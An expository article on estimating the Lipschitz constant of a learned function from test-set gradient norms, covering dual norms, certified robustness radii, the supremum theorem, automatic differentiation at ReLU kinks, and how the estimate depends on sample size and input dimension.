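# Estimating the Lipschitz Constant of a Learned Function from Test Data as a Measure of Adversarial Robustness

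## What is the Lipschitz constant of a learned function, and why does it bear on robustness?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $L$ such that, for any two inputs in a stated domain, the outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. It is a worst-case rate of change. If the constant is 3, moving the input by one unit changes the output by at most 3 units. In machine learning the function is usually a trained model, and the constant limits how much a small change in the input can change the model's output. Researchers therefore use it as a measure of robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes deliberately chosen to make a model fail. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) states the usual expectation that networks with smaller constants should resist such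 attacks better.

The Lipschitz constant of a trained network is rarely known. A common substitute is the largest input gradient (the derivative of the output with respect to the input) found on a test set. Whether this substitute is adequate depends partly on what the true constant would guarantee.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial perturbations of image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. A network's average sensitivity to changes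 in its input is therefore a poor guide to its worst-case sensitivity.

The simplest case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image by the sign of the total. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. They then raised or lowered every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the sign of its weight. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered images.

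### The choice of norms

The definition needs a way to measure distance on each side. For a function $f$ with several inputs and outputs, $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_{\text{out}} \le L\,\|x-x'\|_{\text{in}}$$

holds for all $x$ and $x'$ in the domain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, keep the two norms separate in the same way. A different norm gives a different constant for the same model, and so does a different domain. The function $x^2$ has constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and no finite constant on the whole line. This matters for current systems: as Luo and colleagues recount, standard dot-product self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no finite constant over all possible inputs.

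The choice of input norm reflects which changes an attacker may make. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ lets an attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

A linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$ makes the consequences easy to see. A perturbation $\delta$ changes its output by exactly $w\cdot\delta$. Hölder's inequality gives the limit

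$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

and some $\delta$ always reaches it. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is therefore $\|w\|_q$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$: the norm in which to measure the weights (or, for a curved function, the gradient) when $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the perturbation. Take 784 weights, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, all of size 0.05, and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.25$:

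| Norm that limits the perturbation | Worst perturbation | Lipschitz constant | Largest change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | every pixel moves by 0.25 with the sign of its weight | $\|w\|_1 = 39.2$ | 9.8 |
| $\ell_2$ | a step of length 0.25 along $w$ | $\|w\|_2 = 1.4$ | 0.35 |
| $\ell_1$ | the whole 0.25 on one pixel with the largest weight | $\|w\|_\infty = 0.05$ | 0.0125 |

The $\ell_1$ norm of $w$ determines how much a pixelwise attack can change the output, because each pixel adds its own $\varepsilon|w_i|$ and none of these contributions cancel. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the total grows in proportion to the number of pixels if the average size of the weights stays the same, even though no single pixel moves any further. Using the wrong norm can therefore badly underestimate the change. Multiplying the Euclidean norm of the weights, 1.4, by a pixelwise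 budget of 0.25 predicts a change of 0.35, but a change of 9.8 is possible, which is 28 times larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail on adversarial inputs because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this near-linearity and found evidence against it, in the form of many separate linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version. The dual-norm argument does not require near-linearity, because the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex domain is the largest dual norm of its gradient anywhere in that domain, however much the gradient varies.

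### Whose constant, and over what region

Learning from data involves two functions, and each has a Lipschitz constant. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) write $f$ for the unknown function that produced the observations, with noise added, and $\hat f$ for the estimate of it that a learning procedure builds from them. An attacker feeds altered inputs to $\hat f$, so the Lipschitz constant of $\hat f$ limits how far the output moves.

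The model's constant can be larger or smaller than that of $f$. Suppose two training inputs lie 0.01 apart and noise makes their recorded outputs differ by 0.5. A model that fits both exactly has a constant of at least 50, even if $f$ is flat there. A model that always predicts the same number has a constant of zero, whatever $f$ is.

Much of the statistical work on estimating the Lipschitz constant from data concerns the target function $f$. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023), for example, studies a prediction method that requires the constant of $f$, and analyses a rule that sets it to the smallest value consistent with the data. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that because the constant is a supremum over the whole input space, a partial sample supports a lower confidence bound but no upper one. The constant of the learned function is easier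 to estimate in one respect, since anyone with the trained weights can compute the function's output and gradient at any input without noise. But a finite number of checks can still miss the input where the function is steepest.

A Lipschitz constant can be global, covering the whole domain, or local, covering a small region, usually a ball around one input. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, define the local version by comparing the centre $x$ with every point within distance $r$. Others compare all pairs of points inside the ball, which gives an equal or larger constant. Comparing with the centre is enough for a guarantee about $x$ itself.

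Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the main reason to prefer a local constant. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. Its global constant is large because it reflects only the sharp changes, even though most inputs lie safely in the flat regions. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds available at the time, but a local constant holds for only one input.

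### From the constant to a certificate

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin at an input is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. Changing the prediction requires closing the gap between the predicted class's logit and at least one other, and the Lipschitz constant limits how quickly such a gap can close as the input changes.

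Let $c$ be the predicted class at $x$, let $j$ be a rival, and let $g_j = f_c - f_j$ be the difference of their logits. Suppose $g_j$ has local constant $L_j$ on the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. For any perturbation $\delta$ inside that ball, the definition gives

$$g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\| < g_j(x)/L_j$, and until then $j$ cannot overtake $c$. The prediction stands if this holds for every rival at once, so nothing changes for any $\delta$ with

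$$\|\delta\| < \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}\right\}.$$

This is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction at $x$, whatever method an attacker uses. Hein and Andriushchenko proved it in 2017 by integrating the gradient along the path from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived it directly from the Lipschitz inequality, as above, and illustrated it with two lines through the value of $g_j$ at $x$, with slopes $L_j$ and $-L_j$. The function has to stay between these lines, so it cannot reach zero before the lower one does.

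Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", and the local Lipschitz constant is 8 for the cat–dog difference and 50 for the cat–truck difference. Changing the prediction to "dog" takes a perturbation of at least $2/8 = 0.25$, and changing it to "truck" takes at least $5/50 = 0.1$. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.1, even though "dog" has a higher score than "truck". If the constants hold only in a ball of radius 0.08 around the photograph, the certified radius drops to 0.08. A larger ball raises this limit but may include steeper regions, which would raise the constants, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the ball radius that gives the largest certified radius.

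Suppose someone underestimates the cat–truck constant as 20. The formula then returns 0.25, but the prediction could still change at 0.11. The argument works only if the denominator is an upper bound on the true $L_j$, and an estimate from sampled gradients errs by being too low. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, made this point about approximations of the local constant. Luo and colleagues (2026) repeat it, noting that estimates that apply extreme value statistics to sampled gradient norms may be tighter than a proven bound but do not certify robustness.

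Proven upper bounds have the opposite weakness, because they can be too high. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer of AlexNet separately, and the product of such bounds is a bound for the layers in sequence. The eight values they listed run from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. With a constant that large, a margin of 10 guarantees an unchanged prediction only for perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 0.00001, which is useless in practice. As they noted, a large upper bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

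A single Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole logit vector also gives a certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that in the Euclidean norm this radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, where the $\sqrt2$ is needed because one logit can fall while another rises. Luo and colleagues generalise the factor to $2^{1-1/p}$ when the $\ell_p$ norm measures both inputs and outputs, which makes it 2 for pixelwise perturbations. If the logit vector in the example has constant 40, the radius is $2/(1.41\times 40)\approx 0.035$, about a third of what the separate constants gave. The radius is smaller partly because the smallest gap is divided by a constant that has to cover every direction of the output. That constant may also be large because two logits rise and fall steeply together, even though their difference barely changes.

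The certificate also shows that robust classifiers can exist even when trained ones are not robust. Suppose examples of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart. Yang and colleagues score each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by $r$, and predict the class with the lowest score. On any example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Each score has Lipschitz constant $1/r$, so moving the input by at most $r$ raises the correct class's score by at most 1 and lowers the others by at most 1, and no other score falls below the correct one.

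They then measured the separation in real data. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the closest two training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. Yet networks trained on such data in 2020 fell well short of the robustness that this separation allows. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that such a gap can arise whatever the training method. For any dataset size, there are families of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack. The existence of a smooth solution is therefore no evidence that the learned function is smooth.

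### Regression and classification

In regression, the Lipschitz constant bounds the effect of a perturbation directly, without a margin, because the output is itself the quantity of interest. If $\hat f$ has constant $L$ in the norm used to measure the perturbation, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves the prediction by at most $L\varepsilon$. For example, with $L=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the prediction moves by at most 0.3.

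A bound on movement is still not a bound on error. Peng and Yang measure robustness by the gap between the prediction at the altered input and the true value at the original one, and this gap obeys

$$|\hat f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le |\hat f(x)-f(x)| + L\varepsilon.$$

The constant controls only the last term. A model that predicts the same number everywhere has $L=0$ and may be wrong everywhere. The smoothness of the target $f$ also matters, because it affects the best achievable error. Peng and Yang showed that the best achievable worst-case error is, up to constant factors, the ordinary estimation error plus a term that depends on the attack size and the smoothness of $f$. Below a critical attack size, the added term does not change the order of the total.

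In classification, a change in the logits matters only if it changes which logit is largest, so $L$ alone does not determine robustness. A model with a logit difference of 5 at some input and a constant of 10 has a certified radius of 0.5 there. Another model with a difference of 0.4 and a constant of 2 has a radius of only 0.2, although its constant is one fifth as large. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the constant tenfold without changing any prediction.

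Hein and Andriushchenko noted that the ratio of gap to constant is exact for linear classifiers, so some perturbation just beyond the certified radius changes the predicted class. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s has a single logit, $w\cdot x+b$, whose sign decides the class, so its radius against pixelwise changes is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_1$. The model misclassified 1.6% of images without any perturbation, so an error rate of 99% at $\varepsilon=0.25$ means that about 97% of images were correctly classified but had a radius of no more than 0.25.

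## How is the largest gradient norm over a test set computed, and what does it bound?

The largest gradient norm over a test set, called the test-set maximum, is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, except in one technical case involving kinks in the function.

It is reasonable to settle for a lower bound because the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute or even approximate. Khromov and Singh (2023) note in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the input dimension.

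### The supremum theorem

Suppose $f$ is Lipschitz and continuously differentiable on an open convex set $X$. Its Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. With a single output, it is just the gradient written as a row. The theorem is

$$L=\sup_{x\in X}\|J(x)\|,\qquad \|J\|=\max_{v\ne 0}\frac{\|Jv\|_{\text{out}}}{\|v\|_{\text{in}}}.$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no value of $\|J(x)\|$ exceeds. The norm $\|J\|$ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the function has a single output, this norm equals the dual norm of the gradient, for the same reason as with the linear function $w\cdot x$.

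Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, give the proof in two parts. The first shows that no Jacobian norm exceeds $L$. By the definition of $L$, a small step $tv$ from $x$ changes the output by at most $L\,t\,\|v\|$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the change in output divided by $t$ tends to the derivative $J(x)v$. Hence $\|J(x)v\|\le L\|v\|$ for every direction $v$, so $\|J(x)\|\le L$.

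The second half shows that $L$ is no larger than the supremum. Take any two points $x$ and $y$ and walk from one to the other in a straight line. At time $t$ the walker is at $z_t=x+t(y-x)$ and the output changes at rate $J(z_t)(y-x)$. Adding up these changes gives

$$\|f(y)-f(x)\|=\left\|\int_0^1 J(z_t)(y-x)\,dt\right\|\le \sup_{z\in X}\|J(z)\|\;\|y-x\|.$$

This half needs convexity because the whole line has to stay inside $X$. Suppose the domain is two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, and the function equals 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Its gradient is zero everywhere, yet its Lipschitz constant is $1/0.1=10$. The bound can also fail on a connected domain. In a narrow U-shaped corridor with arms 10 units long and a wall 0.1 thick between them, let $f$ be the distance walked from one end. The gradient norm is 1 throughout, but the two ends are 0.1 apart and their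 outputs differ by about 20, which gives a slope of about 200. Jordan and Dimakis left convexity out of their statement of the theorem although their proof uses it, as Nazarov and colleagues pointed out.

The condition matters because real data seldom fill a convex region. For example, the average of two photographs is a double exposure, and few data sets contain double exposures.

### From the test set to the whole domain

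Let $S$ be the test set and let $\mathcal D^+$ be the region where data occur, together with its close surroundings. Khromov and Singh call the largest gradient norm over $\mathcal D^+$ the effective Lipschitz constant. The three quantities form a chain:

$$\max_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|\;\le\;\sup_{x\in\mathcal D^+}\|J(x)\|\;\le\;L.$$

The first inequality holds because the test points belong to $\mathcal D^+$, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. The second follows from the first half of the proof, so it holds whether or not the domain is convex. Khromov and Singh mostly took $S$ to be the training set, but the argument is the same for any sample of the data.

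The effective constant matters most for adversarial perturbations. If $\mathcal D^+$ has gaps, this constant may not limit the slope between two distant data points, as in the corridor. But adversarial perturbations are small, and if $\mathcal D^+$ contains the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an input, a perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$ moves the output by at most $\varepsilon$ times the effective constant, because a ball is convex. The test-set maximum doesn't guarantee this bound, because it may be smaller than the effective constant.

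If the largest gradient norm over the test set is 13, the true Lipschitz constant is at least 13, and at the input where that maximum occurs, there is a direction in which the output starts to change at that rate. The maximum gives no upper bound, so a function with a test-set maximum of 0.5 could have a true constant of 0.5 or 5,000. Standard self-attention has an infinite constant over all inputs, so every test-set maximum underestimates it.

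### An example on the unit square

Take the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2-6)+x_1$$

on the square where both inputs run from 0 to 1. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and many neural networks consist of ReLUs and linear maps. Over most of the square the expression in brackets is negative, so $f$ is simply $x_1$, with gradient $(1,0)$ and Euclidean norm 1. The bracket is positive only in a triangle at the top right corner, with sides of $1/3$ and $1/4$ along the edges of the square and an area of $1/24$. There the gradient is $(1+3,\,4)=(4,4)$, with norm $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.66$.

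The Lipschitz constant is therefore about 5.66. The slope between $(6/7,6/7)$ and $(1,1)$ confirms this, since the output rises from $6/7$ to 2 over a distance of about 0.202. If the attacker may change each input separately by up to $\varepsilon$, the relevant gradient norm is the sum of absolute values, and the constant is 8.

If 20 test points are drawn uniformly at random, all of them miss the corner with probability $(23/24)^{20}\approx 0.43$. The test-set maximum is then 1, less than a fifth of the true value, and because all 20 gradients are identical, the error can't be detected from them. In the other 57% of cases, at least one point lands in the corner and the estimate is exactly right. The probability of a miss falls as the test set grows, at a rate that depends on how much of the data lies in the steep region.

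The output can also change sharply near a test point where the gradient is small. At $(0.85, 0.85)$, just outside the corner, the gradient norm is 1, which suggests that a step of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1. But a step of that length towards $(1,1)$ enters the steep region and changes the output by about 0.52.

For the same function, the effective constant can differ from the constant on the whole domain. If data occur only where $x_1$ is below 0.5, and their close surroundings reach no further than 0.6, the effective constant is 1. No test set drawn from such data, however large, could reveal the corner. Whether missing the corner counts as an error depends on whether an attacker can push inputs that far.

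### The procedure

Computing the test-set maximum takes five steps:

1. Choose the output to differentiate: a logit, a difference of two logits, a probability or the loss (the penalty that training minimises).
2. Choose the norm for perturbations and, if there are several outputs, a norm for the change in output.
3. Compute the gradient or Jacobian with respect to the input at each test point, with the trained weights held fixed.
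4. Compute its dual norm or operator norm.
5. Keep the largest value, and record the test point that produced it.

The choice of output can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Take a classifier with two classes, and let $g$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other. The probability of the correct class is $p=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the usual loss is $-\log p$. Differentiating gives

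$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\nabla g,\qquad \nabla(-\log p)=-(1-p)\nabla g.$$

If the logit difference has a gradient of norm 10, then at $p=0.5$, where the classifier is undecided, the probability has a gradient of norm 2.5 and the loss has one of norm 5. At $p=0.999$, where the classifier is confident and correct, both norms are about 0.01. An accurate classifier is confident and correct on most test points, so a few uncertain or misclassified points tend to determine the largest loss gradient. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm. The constant of the probabilities is therefore at most half that of the logits. The logit difference is the natural choice for comparison with a margin.

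The gradient norm also depends on the units of the input. Image classifiers usually receive normalised pixels. Khromov and Singh, for instance, subtracted a mean from each colour channel and divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Dividing a gradient with respect to these normalised pixels by 0.225 makes it about 4.4 times larger and converts it to apply to perturbations on the original scale from 0 to 1.

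With one output, backpropagation gives the whole gradient in a single backward pass, and the dual norm is a simple sum or maximum. With several outputs, the difficulty depends on the norms. If the change in output is measured by the largest change in any one logit, the operator norm is the largest dual norm among the rows of the Jacobian $J$. If both norms are Euclidean, it is the largest singular value of $J$, usually found by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector $v$ of length 1, then repeatedly computes $J^{\top}(Jv)$ and rescales the result to length 1 to get the next $v$. Each round turns $v$ further towards the direction that $J$ stretches most, and $\|Jv\|$ rises towards the operator norm. Stopping early gives a value that is too low, so the result is still a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

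Power iteration does not require the full Jacobian $J$, because the products $Jv$ and $J^{\top}u$ each take one pass through the network. Khromov and Singh, however, computed full Jacobians in batches. Their own power iteration was almost ten times faster in some cases than the standard PyTorch routine.

Some researchers use the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) notes that a randomised method can estimate it from vector products alone, and that it is never smaller than the operator norm. This may help in training, since pushing down the Frobenius norm also pushes down the operator norm, but it is a drawback for measurement. With 1,000 outputs, the Frobenius norm can be up to $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ times the operator norm, so its maximum over a test set gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the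 true constant.

### What it costs

The full calculation takes a lot of computation for a large image classifier. Khromov and Singh worked out how much for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ input values, so a single pass over the data requires about 1.2 million Jacobians of size 1,000 by 150,528, each taking up about 600 megabytes in 32-bit format. They compared this with training ResNet50, a standard image network, which takes roughly 106,000 gradient evaluations, each on a batch of 1,024 images. They concluded that measuring one saved copy of the network takes almost as much computation as training it, so they used random subsets of 200,000 images for ResNet50 and 50,000 for a vision transformer.

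Using the validation set instead of the training set, and a single logit difference instead of the full Jacobian, greatly reduces the computation. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 images, about 24 times fewer than the training set. A single logit difference needs one backward pass per image, while building a full Jacobian row by row needs 1,000.

Another method is to compute the slope between every pair of test points. The largest slope is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. The slopes also tend to be lower than the largest gradient norm, because on a convex domain the slope between two points is at most the average gradient norm along the line joining them. In a small fully connected network, Khromov and Singh found a largest gradient norm of 0.37 before training and 19.4 after 50,000 passes through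 the data. The largest pairwise slopes were 0.17 and 8.8. The pairwise slope can be larger, however, if a function is flat at two points but changes value between them, because both gradients are then zero while the slope is not.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

The theorem above assumes a continuously differentiable function, but a ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. This hardly matters in exact arithmetic, because a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing where the derivative doesn't exist. *ExLipBaB* (2026), which presents an exact algorithm for piecewise linear networks, uses the same fact to compute the constant of such a network as the largest operator norm among its linear pieces, since the boundaries between pieces don't change it.

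To cover the kinks themselves, Jordan and Dimakis used the Clarke Jacobian. At a kink, it is the set of limits of the Jacobians at differentiable points approaching the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For a ReLU at zero, this set contains every slope from 0 to 1. They proved that the supremum theorem still holds when this set replaces the ordinary Jacobian, for functions with any number of outputs.

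Software does not compute the Clarke Jacobian, though. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule one operation at a time, and PyTorch sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis gave an example in which this goes wrong:

$$2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This expression equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere and its Clarke Jacobian at zero contains only the number 1. At zero, PyTorch returns $2-0+0=2$. If a test point lands exactly there, the test-set maximum is twice the true constant, so the lower bound fails in this case. Nazarov and colleagues note that the relative error can be even larger, since automatic differentiation can return a nonzero slope for a function that is zero everywhere. Automatic differentiation can also return a slope that is too small, which leaves the lower bound intact. In an example from *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth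 autodiff* (2024), the slope is $1/3$ on one side of zero and 2 on the other, and the software returns 0.

Such failures require a coincidence, such as the two ReLUs in the first example bending at exactly the same input. Jordan and Dimakis proved that automatic differentiation always returns a member of the Clarke Jacobian if the kinks are in general position, which roughly means that they cross only as randomly placed surfaces would. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition, but networks with tied weights, such as convolutional networks, do not necessarily satisfy it, because they are a special subset of all possible choices.

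Rounding makes exact zeros more common than the theory suggests. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and ran it on handwritten digits. Changing the ReLU's derivative at zero from 0 to 1 altered at least one gradient for 40% of the weight sets in 32-bit arithmetic, all of them in 16-bit and none in 64-bit. These were gradients with respect to the weights, but input gradients pass through the same ReLUs. The test-set maximum comes from a single point, so it takes little compute to check it by recomputing the gradient there in 64-bit arithmetic and at a few slightly shifted inputs. A value that belongs to a real linear piece will usually stay the same under a small enough shift, while an artefact of a kink will disappear.

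### The measure in use

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, estimated the Lipschitz constant of the loss as the largest dual norm of its gradient over a set of points, and stated that this underestimates the constant. During training, they computed this maximum over each mini-batch, the small group of examples in one training step, and added a penalty proportional to it. To measure a finished model's robustness, they computed it over the full test set.

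They also reported the maximum norm of the model's Jacobian, measuring input changes by Euclidean distance and output changes by the largest change in any single output. On the same CIFAR-10 test images, one undefended network had a maximum of 85.2 for the loss and 13.7 for the model. A reported "Lipschitz estimate" therefore means little without the output and norms used to compute it. Their defended models had lower maxima and resisted attacks better.

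They argued that the estimate was accurate enough for their purposes, partly because it gave meaningful robustness guarantees while products of layer bounds were at least $10^{12}$. This is weak support because a guarantee requires an upper bound and the estimate is a lower bound. The gap between the estimate and a very loose upper bound doesn't show how close the estimate is to the true constant.

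The same three researchers and Jeff Calder were more cautious in a second paper from that year, *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder et al., 2018). They warned that the largest gradient norm over the training data "can be a gross underestimate", because the theorem requires the supremum over the entire domain. The warning applies equally to test data, as the unit square shows.

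Later work has changed where the points come from and how to combine the norms. Nazarov and colleagues sample the whole input domain instead of the data, to estimate $L$ itself rather than the effective constant. Their adaptive version divides the domain into boxes and repeatedly samples the box with the highest score. The score is the largest norm found there so far plus a bonus, which is larger for boxes with few samples or widely varying norms. From time to time the algorithm splits the highest-scoring box in half. Every value it returns is still a lower bound on $L$, provided that automatic differentiation returns elements of the Clarke Jacobian.

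*Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models compressed to very low numerical precision, uses the average gradient norm instead, on the grounds that a maximum over sampled points reflects only local steepness at those points. It calls the average an often more practical estimate of the constant. But the average depends on the same points and can never exceed their maximum, so it is a worse estimate of the constant. Khromov and Singh had already cautioned that the average can be much smaller than the maximum and cannot by itself support claims about the Lipschitz constant. On the unit square, the average gradient norm over infinitely many uniformly distributed test points is about 1.19, while the constant is 5.66.

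## How does the estimate depend on the number of test points and the input dimension?

Adding points to a test set can raise the test-set maximum but never lower it. The dimension of the data strongly affects how quickly the maximum approaches the effective Lipschitz constant. One guarantee holds in every dimension, because it limits how many inputs have gradients steeper than the test-set maximum, not how steep those gradients are.

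### What the test points guarantee in any dimension

Let the $n$ test points be independent draws from the data distribution, and let $m$ be the largest gradient norm among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the test set, a new input $X$ from the same distribution satisfies

$$P\big(\|\nabla f(X)\|>m\big)\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about $3/10{,}000$, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of inputs have a larger gradient norm than every test point.

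To prove this, let $s$ be the right-hand side and consider the group of inputs with the largest gradient norms that makes up a share $s$ of the distribution. If at least one test point belongs to this group, then $m$ is at least the smallest gradient norm in the group, so at most a share $s$ of inputs can have a gradient norm above $m$. The guarantee can fail only if all $n$ test points fall outside the group, which has probability $(1-s)^n\le e^{-sn}=\delta$.

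This argument does not depend on the input dimension, so 10,000 points give the same guarantee in two dimensions as in 150,528. On the unit square of the previous section, 20 points guarantee only that the function is steeper than the estimate on at most 15% of inputs. The steep corner covers about 4.2% of the square, so missing it is consistent with the guarantee. A test set needs 71 points to have a 95% chance of including one in the corner.

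The guarantee applies to a quantile of the gradient norms and does not bound their supremum. The excluded 0.03% is 300 inputs in a million, and their gradient norms could be any size. An attacker also chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random, and a perturbed photograph is not a draw from the distribution of photographs. Control engineers face the same limitation. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that guarantees from random samples generally allow a small share of violations, and that ruling them out requires a Lipschitz assumption on the quantity being checked. Here that quantity is the gradient norm, so the assumption would have to limit how fast the gradient changes.

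The proof also requires the steep group to be fixed before the test points are drawn. Training breaks this condition because it can flatten the function at the points it uses, so the guarantee doesn't cover the maxima that Khromov and Singh computed over training data. Selecting a model on the test set weakens the guarantee less. If someone trains $k$ models and keeps the one with the lowest test-set maximum, the guarantee has to hold for all $k$ at once, and the share rises to $\ln(k/\delta)/n$, which is 0.076% for 100 models and 10,000 points.

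### How fast the gap closes at a smooth peak

Suppose the gradient norm has a single peak of height $L$ at a point $x^*$ inside the region where data occur, and equals $L-a\|x-x^*\|^2$ nearby. A test point then has a gradient norm within $t$ of $L$ only if it lies within distance $\sqrt{t/a}$ of $x^*$. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of that radius has a volume proportional to $t^{d/2}$, so a random point lands in it with probability of about $c\,t^{d/2}$ for some constant $c$. The expected number of such points among $n$ is $nc\,t^{d/2}$, which reaches 1 at

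$$t\approx(cn)^{-2/d}.$$

The gap between the test-set maximum and the peak therefore shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$, and halving it takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many points.

For example, suppose the test points are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 and the gradient norm at distance $r$ from the centre is $10(1-r^2)$. (The function $10(r-r^3/3)$ has this gradient norm except at the centre, where it has a kink that doesn't affect the result.) The true constant is 10, and for $d\ge 2$ the average gap between it and the estimate from $n$ points is $10\,n^{-2/d}$ times a factor between about 0.88 and 1.

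| Dimension $d$ | $n^{-2/d}$ for $n=10{,}000$ | Average test-set maximum (true value 10) | Points needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 9.999 | 2 times as many |
| 10 | 0.158 | 8.54 | 32 times as many |
| 100 | 0.832 | 1.78 | about $10^{15}$ times as many |

In 100 dimensions, nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface, where the gradient norm is small. A single random point gives an estimate of 0.2 on average, and using 10,000 points raises this average only to 1.8.

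The law describes how fast the gap shrinks, but not its initial size. If the gradient norm varied only from 9 at the surface to 10 at the centre, the same 10,000 points in 100 dimensions would give about 9.2, an error of 8%. So a test-set maximum in high dimension may well be accurate, but more test points hardly help to check it, because observed values between 0 and 1.8 are consistent with a peak of either 2 or 10.

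Taking the maximum gradient norm over a test set amounts to pure random search, the simplest method of global optimisation, which evaluates a function at random points and keeps the best value. Here the points come from the data distribution. For $n$ points drawn uniformly in $d$ dimensions, *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves an upper bound of order $n^{-2/d}$ on the average gap between the best value found and the true maximum, once $n$ is large enough. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, list the more general rate $n^{-\kappa/d}$ for a function that falls away from its maximum like distance to the power $\kappa$. The exponent $\kappa$ is 2 for a smooth peak and 1 for a pointed one, so the gap closes more slowly when the peak is pointed.

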